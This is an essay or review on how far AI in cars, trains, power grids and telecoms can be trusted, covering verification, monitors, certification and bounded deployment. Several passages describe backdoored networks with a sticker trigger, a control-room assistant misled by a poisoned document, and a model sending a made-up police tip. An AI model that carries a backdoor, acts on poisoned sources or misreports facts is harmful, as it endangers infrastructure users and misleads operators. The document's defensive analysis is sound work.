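Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network answers "lorry" for all of 1,000 noisy copies. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the true share of "lorry" answers is at least 0.993, which gives R = 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, an R of 0.62 covers changing one colour value by 62 per cent of its range, or changing all 150,528 values by only 0.4 of a brightness step on a 255-step scale.

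At 99.9 per cent confidence, a car that processes 10 images a second could receive up to 36 false certificates an hour. Raising the number of unanimous copies per image from 1,000 to about 4,500 would take relatively little extra computation and would cut the chance of a false certificate to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image, which corresponds to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour at 10 images a second.

But the certificate guarantees only that the answer will not change. If the network has mistaken an overturned lorry for an overhead sign, it will make the same mistake on every similar image the certificate covers. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, also points out that the disturbances vision systems meet in practice come from rain, fog and objects that people have altered, none of which is a small change to each pixel.

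### What the verification competitions show

An annual competition tests the limits of exact verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 30 sets of problems, up from 25 sets in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 problems involved 553 networks, from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. The table gives its results on six sets.

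| What the network does | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice obeys stated rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicts power flows in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Grid limits hold within a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Certifies that a controller stays safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | Certificate is valid in every state | 6 | 6 | 0 |
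| Classifies sentences for a chatbot | 4,000 | Answer survives rewording | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Recognises 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Answer survives small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifies images after training for robustness | Not stated | Answer survives small pixel changes | 27 | 11 | 22 |

These figures are weak evidence of how often networks in general are safe, because the organisers and contributors choose the problems, and for the two image sets they deliberately favoured hard ones. But the figures do show that the tools can check small networks with a few physical inputs, such as ACAS Xu, a realistic aviation case. Some of its properties originally took days to check, and three tools now settle all 186, taking no more than about two minutes per property.

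In the chatbot set, a language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verified network receives only 30 of them. The proof therefore covers a classifier with 4,000 parameters, but not the much larger language model that supplies its input.

Training an image-recognition network to be provably robust makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. When each pixel value could change by up to 2/255, less than 1 per cent of its range, one of these networks was right on 83.5 per cent of images and provably right under any such change on 66 per cent. With changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. These error rates are too high for a network that controls a car's brakes.

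Modern architectures are even further from being verifiable. Transformers are the kind of network behind today's language models. To enter one in the competition, the contributors had to cut it down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and at that size it classified only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The National Academies committee judged verification "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. It also saw no feasible way to scale verification to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, and the 2026 results give no reason to revise either judgment.

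Verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The scoring may also miss errors, since the right answer is usually unknown and a false claim of proof is caught only if another tool finds a counterexample. Many verifiers also model the network with exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs it rounds numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs. Anyone who relies on a "proved" verdict therefore adds the verifier to the trusted computing base.

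### Guarding an unverified controller

Where the network is too large to verify, engineers can put a runtime monitor beside it and try to prove the monitor correct. A car's monitor might measure the distance to whatever is ahead and compare it with the car's stopping distance. At 30 metres per second, with half a second's delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres. If something stationary is nearer than that, or about to be, the monitor overrides the network and brakes. The monitor has to brake while there is still room to stop, so its safe region must be one that the car can always stay inside. The controller certificates in the competition involve claims of this kind, and three tools settled all 12.

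The benefit comes from multiplication:

hazard rate = rate of dangerous commands × probability that the monitor misses one

Suppose the network issues a dangerous command once every 100 hours and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those commands. The hazard rate is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, although nobody has verified the network and neither part comes close to that figure alone. To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour with the same network, the monitor could miss only one dangerous command in 10 million.

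The second factor must be the monitor's failure probability when the network is failing, which may be far higher than its average. Suppose the monitor and the network use the same camera, and a low sun blinds that camera in 1 per cent of the dangerous cases. If the monitor misses half of those cases, its overall miss probability is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.0051. The hazard rate rises to 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 50 times the first estimate.

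Making the monitor 100 times better in ordinary conditions would then lower the hazard rate by only 2 per cent. A proof of its code would not help with the low sun either, because the code would be working correctly on a bad measurement. A separate sensor, such as a radar, would help much more. (Putting several models to a vote depends on the same assumption about joint failures.)

*Science of Safe AI* describes a related limit. A monitor has no ground truth to check its measurements against while the system runs. If it allows for every possible measurement error, it will react to hazards that aren't there, and the workshop's participants were concerned that such caution could make a system less safe. For example, a car that stops on a motorway for no reason endangers the car behind it.

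### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed extending this way of working to much more capable AI, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Their scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI's actions meet the specification if the world model is right.

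For the grid assistant, the world model would be the equations of power flow, with ranges for uncertain demand and weather. The specification would set limits on voltages and line loads. The verifier would check each switching plan before anyone carried it out, so nobody would have to verify the language model that suggested it.

One small example in the competition is a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. Verifiers can't check every possible image, so the contributors attached a second network, which acts as a world model and generates the image from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 problems, but their proofs cover only scenes that the generator can produce. If it never produces a fuel truck on the taxiway, the proofs don't cover how the network would steer when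 one is there.

The world model is the weak point of the proposal, because the guarantee is only as reliable as the model. Engineers have long had good equations for power flow, but they have none for what pedestrians will do.

The effort that proof requires is an easier problem to solve, because AI might do the work. Proofs are hard to find, but a small program can check them mechanically, so a person can accept a proof from an AI system without trusting the system. If the proof is wrong, the program rejects it and only time is lost.

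The 2026 competition offers some indirect evidence. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built a verifier called Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second, settling 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, with no recorded errors. AI can evidently write advanced verification software quickly. But nobody has proved Vibecheck itself correct, so a user who accepts its verdicts is trusting AI-written code. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a longer-term goal, requiring tools to supply a proof with each claim that a property holds, which would remove most of the need to trust that code.

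No proof checker can confirm that a specification captures what people wanted, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. An AI system that wrote both the specification and the proof could therefore produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

### Can anyone write the specification?

The main objection to this approach is that the properties people care about most have no formal definition. No formula separates images that contain a pedestrian from those that do not, and *Science of Safe AI* concedes that formal verification often cannot handle such semantic properties. The usual reply is to specify what the system may do rather than what it perceives. The workshop's examples include a car that never exceeds the speed limit and a drone that never hits the ceiling, both easy to write as inequalities.

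The reply works best for the telephone network. Engineers could forbid the AI to change more than 1 per cent of the switches at once, to alter the routes for emergency calls, or to make any change that the network cannot automatically reverse. A program can check all of these rules without perceiving anything, and the first rule would stop the AI from sending one bad setting to every switch in the country at once.

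The grid is nearly as favourable. Much of what makes a grid state safe comes down to limits on voltage, line load and generator output, and the competition's power-flow problems check limits of these kinds. A fuller definition would also require the grid to survive the loss of any one line, which software can calculate. The data are a bigger problem than the definition, because a gate that works from an outdated map of the grid can approve a dangerous plan. Ladner and colleagues also repeat the contributors' caveat that the tested changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

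The reply only partly works for the car. A ban on dangerous actions does not help when the danger comes from failing to act, and a car can obey the speed limit while it drives into someone. The stopping-distance rule is better because it makes the car brake for any solid object ahead, even if the car does not recognise the object as a pedestrian. But the rule does not cover a person standing on the kerb, who is not yet ahead of the car. At 50 kilometres an hour the car needs about 23 metres to stop, so a rule that covered everyone who might step out would make it slow down for every person near the road, leaving it nearly unusable in towns.

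To drive at a useful speed, the car has to predict who will step into the road, and so far only learned components do this well. A large, unverified network is therefore back in the trusted computing base for the decision that the pedestrian's life depends on.

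## The case for trust based on certification, audit and liability

A passenger cannot examine that network, and neither could most engineers. Regulators and safety engineers consider this normal, since train passengers already rely on an institution that inspected the brakes for them and can take the train out of service. On this view, people can trust a system completely if they can rely on the bodies that certify it, audit its maker and hold the maker liable for harm. Failure rates and proofs still matter, but as evidence for a competent outsider to judge.

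The National Academies committee supports much of this, but it does not advocate broad public trust in safety-critical systems that use machine learning. It would rather keep the public informed of the risks and benefits. It also wants makers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used. The current practice is often to presume that a product works until it fails.

### How certification works

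The details differ between industries, but certification usually has six steps. Take a detector that spots obstacles for a driverless train:

1. In the hazard analysis, engineers list what could go wrong and how bad it would be. The detector's main hazard is that it reports a clear track when something is on the line.
2. They assign an integrity level according to the risk. For a freight train, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, use level 3 of 4 and a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, because a collision would endanger fewer people than one with a passenger train.
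3. The level determines the evidence. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, the makers of the most critical software have to meet 71 objectives, and those of the least critical regulated level only 26.
4. An independent assessor reviews the evidence.
5. Change control obliges the maker to analyse and retest every later modification, and sometimes to have the system certified again.
6. Operators report accidents and near misses, investigators look for the causes, and the regulator can order a repair to every system of that type.

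The National Academies committee notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally gets involved early in development, while the road safety regulator more often does so near the end.

The committee regards learning from incidents as essential to keeping trust. It proposes an independent, publicly funded body to which makers would report every crash and near miss in which a system misread its surroundings. The body would analyse the causes and publish results regularly, and makers would then have to upgrade systems already in use. If makers also reported hours of use, the body could calculate failure rates, which is not possible from voluntary incident lists.

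### Why the older standards fit learned components badly

IEC 61508, DO-178C and ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, assume that engineers first write down what the software must do and then write code to match. DO-178C requires them to trace code to requirements and requirements to tests. The National Academies committee observes that the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. No group of weights in the network corresponds to the requirement "detect a fallen tree".

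The usual measure of thorough testing is also of little use for neural networks. For the most critical aircraft software, testers must show that they have exercised every decision in the code. A neural network's code is mostly multiplications and additions, with few decisions, and processing a single image runs nearly all of it. Testers could reach full coverage with a handful of images and learn almost nothing about how the network handles fallen trees.

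Change control has a similar problem, because retraining can alter every weight at once, so the assessor can't skip any part as unchanged. ISO 26262 also allows a lower integrity level when a driver could control the hazard, but a driverless car can't rely on a driver to do that.

According to Gleirscher and colleagues, the railway standard EN 50129 lets designers count redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults, whereas a neural network's mistakes are systematic. They conclude that nobody could certify an AI obstacle detector under the current rail standards alone. safe.trAIn (2025), a German research project on a driverless regional train, likewise found no rail safety standard for AI-based perception.

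Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, trace the difficulty to the rules that link each integrity level to a fixed set of measures against software faults. There is no agreed set for machine learning. Adler and Klaes propose that makers instead write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the measures they chose are sufficient for the particular use.

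### What newer standards and guidance ask for

Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, the maker writes the safety case, and the standard supplies long checklists of hazards and weak arguments to address. It does not prescribe a design, and Gleirscher and colleagues note that it sets no numerical targets like those attached to integrity levels.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, does something similar for AI in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers use it with ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics, and ISO 21448. They begin an assurance argument early and then derive safety requirements for the AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the inputs to that derivation, including the range of situations the AI may meet, the hazard analysis,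 and weaknesses found in operation.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the hardest step to its users, which is converting the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the document assumes somebody has already done this, but nobody has for cars that drive themselves and may hand control back to a person. Language models raise further problems, and *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the existing solutions for vehicles incomplete, for example where a slow answer delays the steering.

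Aviation regulators have concentrated on the learning process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance adds "learning assurance", with separate checks on the training data, the trained model, and the model running on the aircraft's computer. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which the maker freezes before release, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Existing change control can handle a frozen model, since each new version is a new design to assess, but it has no obvious way to handle a model that differs from one flight to the next.

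Standards bodies are also working across industries. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes the properties and difficulties of AI in safety functions, and a working group formed in late 2023 took on writing the requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The National Academies committee expected those requirements to form the basis of later standards for cars, machinery and industrial processes.

AI agents are further behind. Al-Refai and colleagues propose graded certification for them, modelled on the systems used for aviation and cars. Their audit requirements include tamper-evident logs, records of which version of each policy was in force, and a clear division of responsibility. With these, an auditor could find out whether the grid assistant or an operator had opened a particular circuit breaker, and on whose authority.

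### An assurance case for a driverless train

A short assurance case for the train can start from the claim that its detector will miss an obstacle less than once in 10 million hours. Gleirscher and colleagues argue for this with a design for freight trains that travel at up to 120 kilometres an hour. Each detection module has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train carries three modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track, so it fails to brake for an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

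Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles, and that an obstacle or a badly degraded image turns up twice a day. If the misses are independent, then

chance that one module misses = 0.04² = 0.0016

chance that all three miss = 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹

hazard rate = 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 300 times better than the limit. One module alone would have a hazard rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 1,000 times too high. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its own inputs but would also be far too high.)

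Nearly all of the improvement comes from assuming that the channels fail independently. If all six missed the same one obstacle in 10,000, perhaps a grey tarpaulin at dusk, the hazard rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 83 times the limit. To meet the limit, shared misses would have to affect no more than about one obstacle in 800,000. Gleirscher and colleagues propose to test independence by recording which pixels each of two channels relied on and checking statistically whether the two sets are related. The test would detect channels that work in much the same way, but two channels that rely on different pixels may still both fail to recognise the tarpaulin.

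The second half of the case concerns the quality of the learned component. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, take known weaknesses of AI and turn each into requirements that an assessor can mark as met or not met. Their example is a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. They score it by dividing the overlap between the marked area and the true track by the total area the two cover. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report how far the safe.trAIn project got in applying the same method to obstacle detection.

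| Claim | What the evidence has to show | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The labels on the training images are accurate | Labellers know the guidelines, people check a set share of labels, and label errors have little effect on the score | Methods available |
| Synthetic images are a fair substitute for real ones | The network scores about the same on both, and its neurons respond in similar ways | Not demonstrated |
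| The network copes with foreseeable conditions | The score stays above a threshold in poor light, bad weather, and with dust on the lens | Methods available |
| It copes with rare situations | Engineers can find such situations, and the system recognises unfamiliar scenes | Not demonstrated |
| It stays accurate as its surroundings change | A monitor detects falling performance during operation | Methods exist but not yet applied |
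| Deliberate attacks are not relevant | Experts approve a written argument that attacks are very unlikely | Argument only |

Zeller and Schnitzer list 22 concerns. They identify suitable methods for 17, could not demonstrate that four were under control, and set one aside because the obstacles will not change much over a train's lifetime. An assessor could reasonably refuse approval because of the gaps, since a detector is most likely to fail in rare situations. An assurance case has the advantage of making these gaps visible, unlike a certificate that records only a pass.

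The table also does not show that a given overlap score corresponds to missing 4 per cent of obstacles, which is the figure the calculation needs. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the thresholds to a panel of experts and warn that fixed thresholds for a component can create false confidence, because their effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear.

CLEARSY (2026), a company that sells railway safety systems, proposes a design to avoid this gap, in which a learned component suggests a path and a conventional controller accepts it only after confirming that the track is free. The safety argument relies only on the controller and places no requirement on the machine learning. The design again relies on a small trusted component, and it works only if the controller can confirm that the track is free without learned perception.

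### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attacks such as tampering with training data. Safety components in electricity supply, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure count as high-risk, so the grid assistant could well qualify. For cars, aircraft and trains, the Act works mainly through each industry's own legislation.

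These duties do not yet apply. The first were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Even then, the Act will not set a maximum failure rate. European standards bodies have to supply the detail.

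The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a network or another device. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products securely and supply security updates. Cars, aircraft and medical devices are largely exempt because they have their own security rules.

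Liability gives makers a reason to do more than the minimum. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A court may presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules or if the maker withholds evidence, so a maker without logs or test records will find it harder to defend itself. Liability is a weaker protection against rare disasters, because a nationwide power cut could cost more than the company responsible is worth, and the company would not pay for the damage beyond that amount.

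### What the public says it would trust

Surveys suggest that people want this kind of assurance. For *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. About 61 per cent were wary of trusting AI, and 75 per cent said they would be more willing to trust it with safeguards such as accuracy monitoring, independent review, standards and certification. But it is easy to agree that safeguards would help, and the questions were about AI in general, not its use in trains or power grids.

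The researchers' larger survey in 2025, of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 46 per cent were willing to trust AI and 70 per cent favoured regulation. It also found that 66 per cent of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. Judging by their behaviour, many people already trust AI more than they say they do, even without certification.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

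Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification and then crashed twice within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS involved no machine learning, and it did what its specification required. The mistakes were in the certification, and official investigations in the United States found them at almost every step:

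- In the hazard analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within about four seconds. One of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.
- Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", which made it easier to justify relying on one sensor.
- During development, Boeing raised the distance that MCAS could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation, and some of the FAA's certification engineers did not know.
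- Much of the independent review was not independent, because the FAA had authorised Boeing employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf.
- After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

Liability did not prevent the crashes either. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA. About $1.77 billion of that was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the victims' families, and $244 million was the criminal penalty.

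Defenders of certification reply that the system eventually corrected itself. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide within days of the second crash, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once per event. Congress then tightened the rules on approval by manufacturers' employees. They are right about this case, but investigators could trace these crashes to one sensor and a few decisions. When a neural network misses an obstacle, there may be no comparable part to replace, and retraining the network could introduce new mistakes.

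The case also suggests that AI certification will need regulators with their own expertise. The FAA relied on Boeing partly because Boeing had more engineers who understood the aircraft, and AI developers have at least as large an advantage over their regulators. The National Academies committee recommends training officials to be "smart customers" who can judge what a maker tells them.

### Whether a process can establish a failure rate

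Critics from the measurement school object that following a process, however carefully, does not show how often the product fails. The standards largely support this objection. DO-178C warns against treating a software level as a failure rate, and ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures but none for software. Two teams could complete the same 71 objectives and receive the same certification for software whose failure rates differ a hundredfold.

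Defenders answer that the process has a good track record, even without a formula. Airliners certified this way very rarely have fatal accidents, and no manufacturer could have demonstrated such a low rate by testing before the aircraft entered service. A regulator can also limit the risk by first approving a system for a narrow use, such as slow freight trains on one line, and widening the approval as the operating record grows.

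Aviation's safety record is strong evidence for certification as aviation has practised it, with specified software, trained pilots and decades of accident investigation. It is much weaker evidence for learned components, because engineers cannot carry out the activities that produced that record, above all tracing code to requirements, on a neural network. Narrow approval with mandatory reporting can still be applied to learned components, but it makes the certificate provisional, and the first passengers have to rely on the train before it has a safety record.

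## The case against complete trust and for systems that survive failure

Those first passengers would be safer if the train could fail to detect an obstacle without hurting anyone, for example because it went very slowly through every level crossing until it had a safety record. A fourth group of researchers and officials would apply this kind of protection wherever AI is used. They think complete trust is the wrong aim, and that society should depend on an AI system only where society can contain the system's failures.

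Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" holds that complex, tightly connected technologies keep having accidents however carefully people run them. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects the same of AI and argues that countries that cope well with recurring accidents could gain more in the long run than a country that merely builds the most advanced systems first.

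### Delegating a task without giving up control

*Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi, 2019) makes the philosophical version of the argument. It defines trusting a system as giving it a task and keeping little or no control over how it does the task, whereas relying on it means keeping some control, above all the ability to stop it.

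Taddeo and colleagues hold that trust is justified only if someone can estimate how likely a system is to behave as expected, and that likelihood is high enough. They think nobody can make that estimate for AI that defends computer networks. An attacker who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden association that changes the system's behaviour only when a trigger appears. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network to classify any stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Such a system behaves normally until the trigger appears, so its past performance can't show that it is safe. Testing every possible input isn't feasible either. Taddeo and colleagues conclude that people may still delegate the work to AI, but only with some form of control.

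One proposal for national infrastructure includes three controls. Suppliers would develop the models and collect the data in house, train the models against simulated attacks, and run a clone of each system in a controlled environment. Any difference between the clone and the deployed system would raise an alarm. The first control is now largely impractical, since hardly any power company could train its own large language model. The clone would reveal tampering with the deployed copy, but it is less useful against a backdoor that was in the model before cloning, because both copies would respond to the trigger in the same way.

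The argument is also stronger for attacks than for accidents. A grid assistant's record does give some evidence of how often it will misread an ordinary alarm next month, if conditions stay the same. The argument doesn't rule out public trust in the service as a whole, either. A household can reasonably trust a grid whose operators do not trust their AI assistant, because the operators' control is part of what makes the grid trustworthy.

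### Bounded deployment in a control room

In *SoK* (2026), a review of 226 sources for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues turn this into a design rule they call bounded deployment. Designers limit what the AI system may do, what it can connect to, and how far the consequences of a mistake can reach. Thapa and colleagues want this to be the default for high-risk or irreversible actions in critical infrastructure.

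The main example is a vendor-supplied AI assistant in the control room of a transmission grid. It draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and the vendor's advisories. Someone tampers with one of those sources. During a disturbance, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks consistent with procedure, and an operator who is short of time accepts it. This puts more stress on neighbouring parts of the grid. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which delays the diagnosis.

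**Least privilege** means giving each program and person only the permissions that their task requires. The assistant could read documents and draft plans but would hold no credentials for the circuit breakers. That alone doesn't prevent this accident, because the operator does the switching, so the control software has to check the operator's commands too. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports similar advice from Michael Hoffman of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, for AI that adjusts industrial equipment. He recommends rejecting values outside the equipment's limits, capping how fast a value can change, flagging anything unusual, and requiring a person to approve safety-related changes.

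**Zero-trust networking** drops the old assumption that a machine inside the company's network can be trusted. The network checks who is making each request and whether they have permission, wherever the request comes from. An intruder who took over the document server could not reach the breakers just by being inside the network. But a false note in an authorised document passes all these checks. Thapa and colleagues similarly point out that records of where data and models came from do not prove that the AI will behave safely.

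**Isolation** limits how far a mistake spreads. If the assistant's output appears only on the operator's screen, and the dispatch software reads the measurements directly, false information from the assistant can't reach the other tools.

**Rollback** restores the last good version of a document, model or setting. It cannot undo a blackout, and it only works if somebody finds out when the trouble began, which may take a long time. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by an executive of the security company Mitiga, cites Anthropic's account of a made-up tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Nobody noticed for 72 days. After a delay that long, a utility that kept backups for 60 days would have no clean version to restore.

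Thapa and colleagues accordingly want researchers to measure the whole time from the first unsafe behaviour to effective containment, where most studies measure only how accurately or quickly a detector works:

time to containment = detection + confirmation + decision + action

Suppose the detector takes 5 seconds, an operator takes 4 minutes to confirm the alarm, a manager takes 10 minutes to decide, and the switching takes 1 minute. If an overloaded line trips after 10 minutes, doubling the detector's speed would not prevent the trip. Giving the operator standing authority to disconnect the assistant and reverse its last recommendation would cut the total response time to about 5 minutes.

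How tightly to limit an AI's autonomy depends on the job. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes four modes of oversight and matches them to infrastructure sectors by task complexity, risk and the severity of the consequences. The paper argues for limiting autonomy because AI can handle uncertainty that statistics can represent, but a cascading failure can go beyond anything in the AI's training.

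Industry practice falls short of this. In the 2026 SANS survey, as reported by Help Net Security, 37 per cent of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, optimisation or process control. Of the operating deployments, 26 per cent could write data or commands back to the control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. For another 26 per cent, respondents were unsure whether the AI could do this, and an operator who doesn't know that has not limited what the AI can do.

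### Manual fallback and practised recovery

The remaining two mechanisms apply after containment has failed. PCAST (2024), the US president's council of science and technology advisers, recommended "minimum viable delivery objectives" for essential services, the least that each service must deliver in a crisis. For a grid, that might be power for hospitals, water pumps and telephone exchanges. Operators can then plan to deliver that minimum using plain measurements and written procedures, without the assistant.

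Some fallbacks are even simpler. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project for poorly funded operators of life-saving services, expects that effective solutions will often come from outside cybersecurity. A likely example is a valve that a worker can turn by hand.

Operators also have to rehearse stopping the AI. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill that would suit the AI in the telephone network. An employee asks an AI agent to make several harmless simulated changes, some of them queued for later, and then withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone else checks whether the queued changes stopped, whether the agent's credentials still work, whether any tasks it had passed to other programs were cancelled, and whether the logs recorded it all.

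In a SANS survey, only 15 per cent of respondents thought their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The figure comes from the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a set of 18 recommendations to the US government from November 2026, which would make the ability to keep operating a central objective of AI security policy.

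### How dependence accumulates

A service that is available 99.99 per cent of the time is down for 0.01 per cent of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 53 minutes. If the control room's assistant needs ten such services to be up at once, among them a cloud computer, a data feed, a login service and the model itself, and they fail independently, then

availability = 0.9999¹⁰ ≈ 0.9990

downtime = 0.0010 × 8,760 ≈ 8.8 hours a year

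Backups, by contrast, reduce downtime. If a customer can use either of two such services, and they fail independently, both are down at once for only about a third of a second a year. If both run on the same cloud and go down with it, that rises to 53 minutes again, and the customer may not know that they share a cloud.

Three outages show how one change can reach a great many customers:

| Outage | Cause | Spread | Recovery |
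|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | A faulty update made security software look for a 21st input value when it had only 20 | About 8.5 million Windows computers, with flights, hospitals and banks disrupted | CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but about 3 per cent of machines were still offline six days later |
| Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025 | Two copies of a program for managing network addresses interfered with each other and left a database with no address | Services that depended on Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia, including banks and messaging apps | Address restored in under 3 hours, full service in about 14 |
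| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that the traffic software loads, past its limit | Websites around the world that route their traffic through Cloudflare | Most traffic back in about 3 hours, everything in under 6 |

None of these was an attack or involved a bad decision by an AI model. But the Cloudflare file listed the inputs for a machine-learning model that classifies visitors as people or bots, and when the file grew too long, the software around the model crashed. A measured error rate for the model would not have included that failure.

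Cloudflare recovered more easily because its engineers could send out an earlier copy of the file. CrowdStrike's customers mostly could not receive a correction because their computers crashed on starting up, so staff had to repair the machines one at a time. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 per cent of the computers and waited, the update would have crashed about 85,000 machines. CrowdStrike later adopted staged releases for such updates.

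Amazon's outage complicates the case for resilience. The company ran several copies of the address program so that the service would survive the loss of one, but the fault lay in how two of those copies interacted. Perrow's theory predicts such accidents because safety devices also make a system more complex.

Similar failures occurred in American aviation in November 2026. A newly installed router at one radio facility in Arkansas flooded the aviation network with data and led to a nationwide halt to departures (Neely, 2026, *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*). MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports that the transportation secretary blamed an improper configuration. Days later, the system that calculates the weight and balance of Delta's aircraft failed, and the airline delayed more than 1,000 flights while crews used manual workarounds,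 which kept aircraft flying but were slow.

Neely takes from the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti a model in which tasks depend on one another and the weakest sets the pace. Making tasks worth 1 per cent of the economy ten times more productive raises output by less than 1 per cent. Making them ten times less productive cuts output by 68 per cent. A standard formula for tasks that are poor substitutes for one another gives both results, if a is the productivity of the affected tasks and normal output is 1:

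output = (0.99 + 0.01 × a⁻⁴)^(−1/4)

With a = 10, output is 1.0025, and with a = 0.1 it is 0.32. The size of this fall depends mostly on the exponent. If people could partly replace the failed tasks with others, the exponent would be smaller and output would fall much less. Manual fallback is one way to make that replacement possible.

When several grid operators use the same AI model, the model becomes a new shared part of these chains. Thapa and colleagues treat this as a common-cause risk, but they concede that evidence on how AI failures spread between systems is sparse, and only 23 of their sources cover it.

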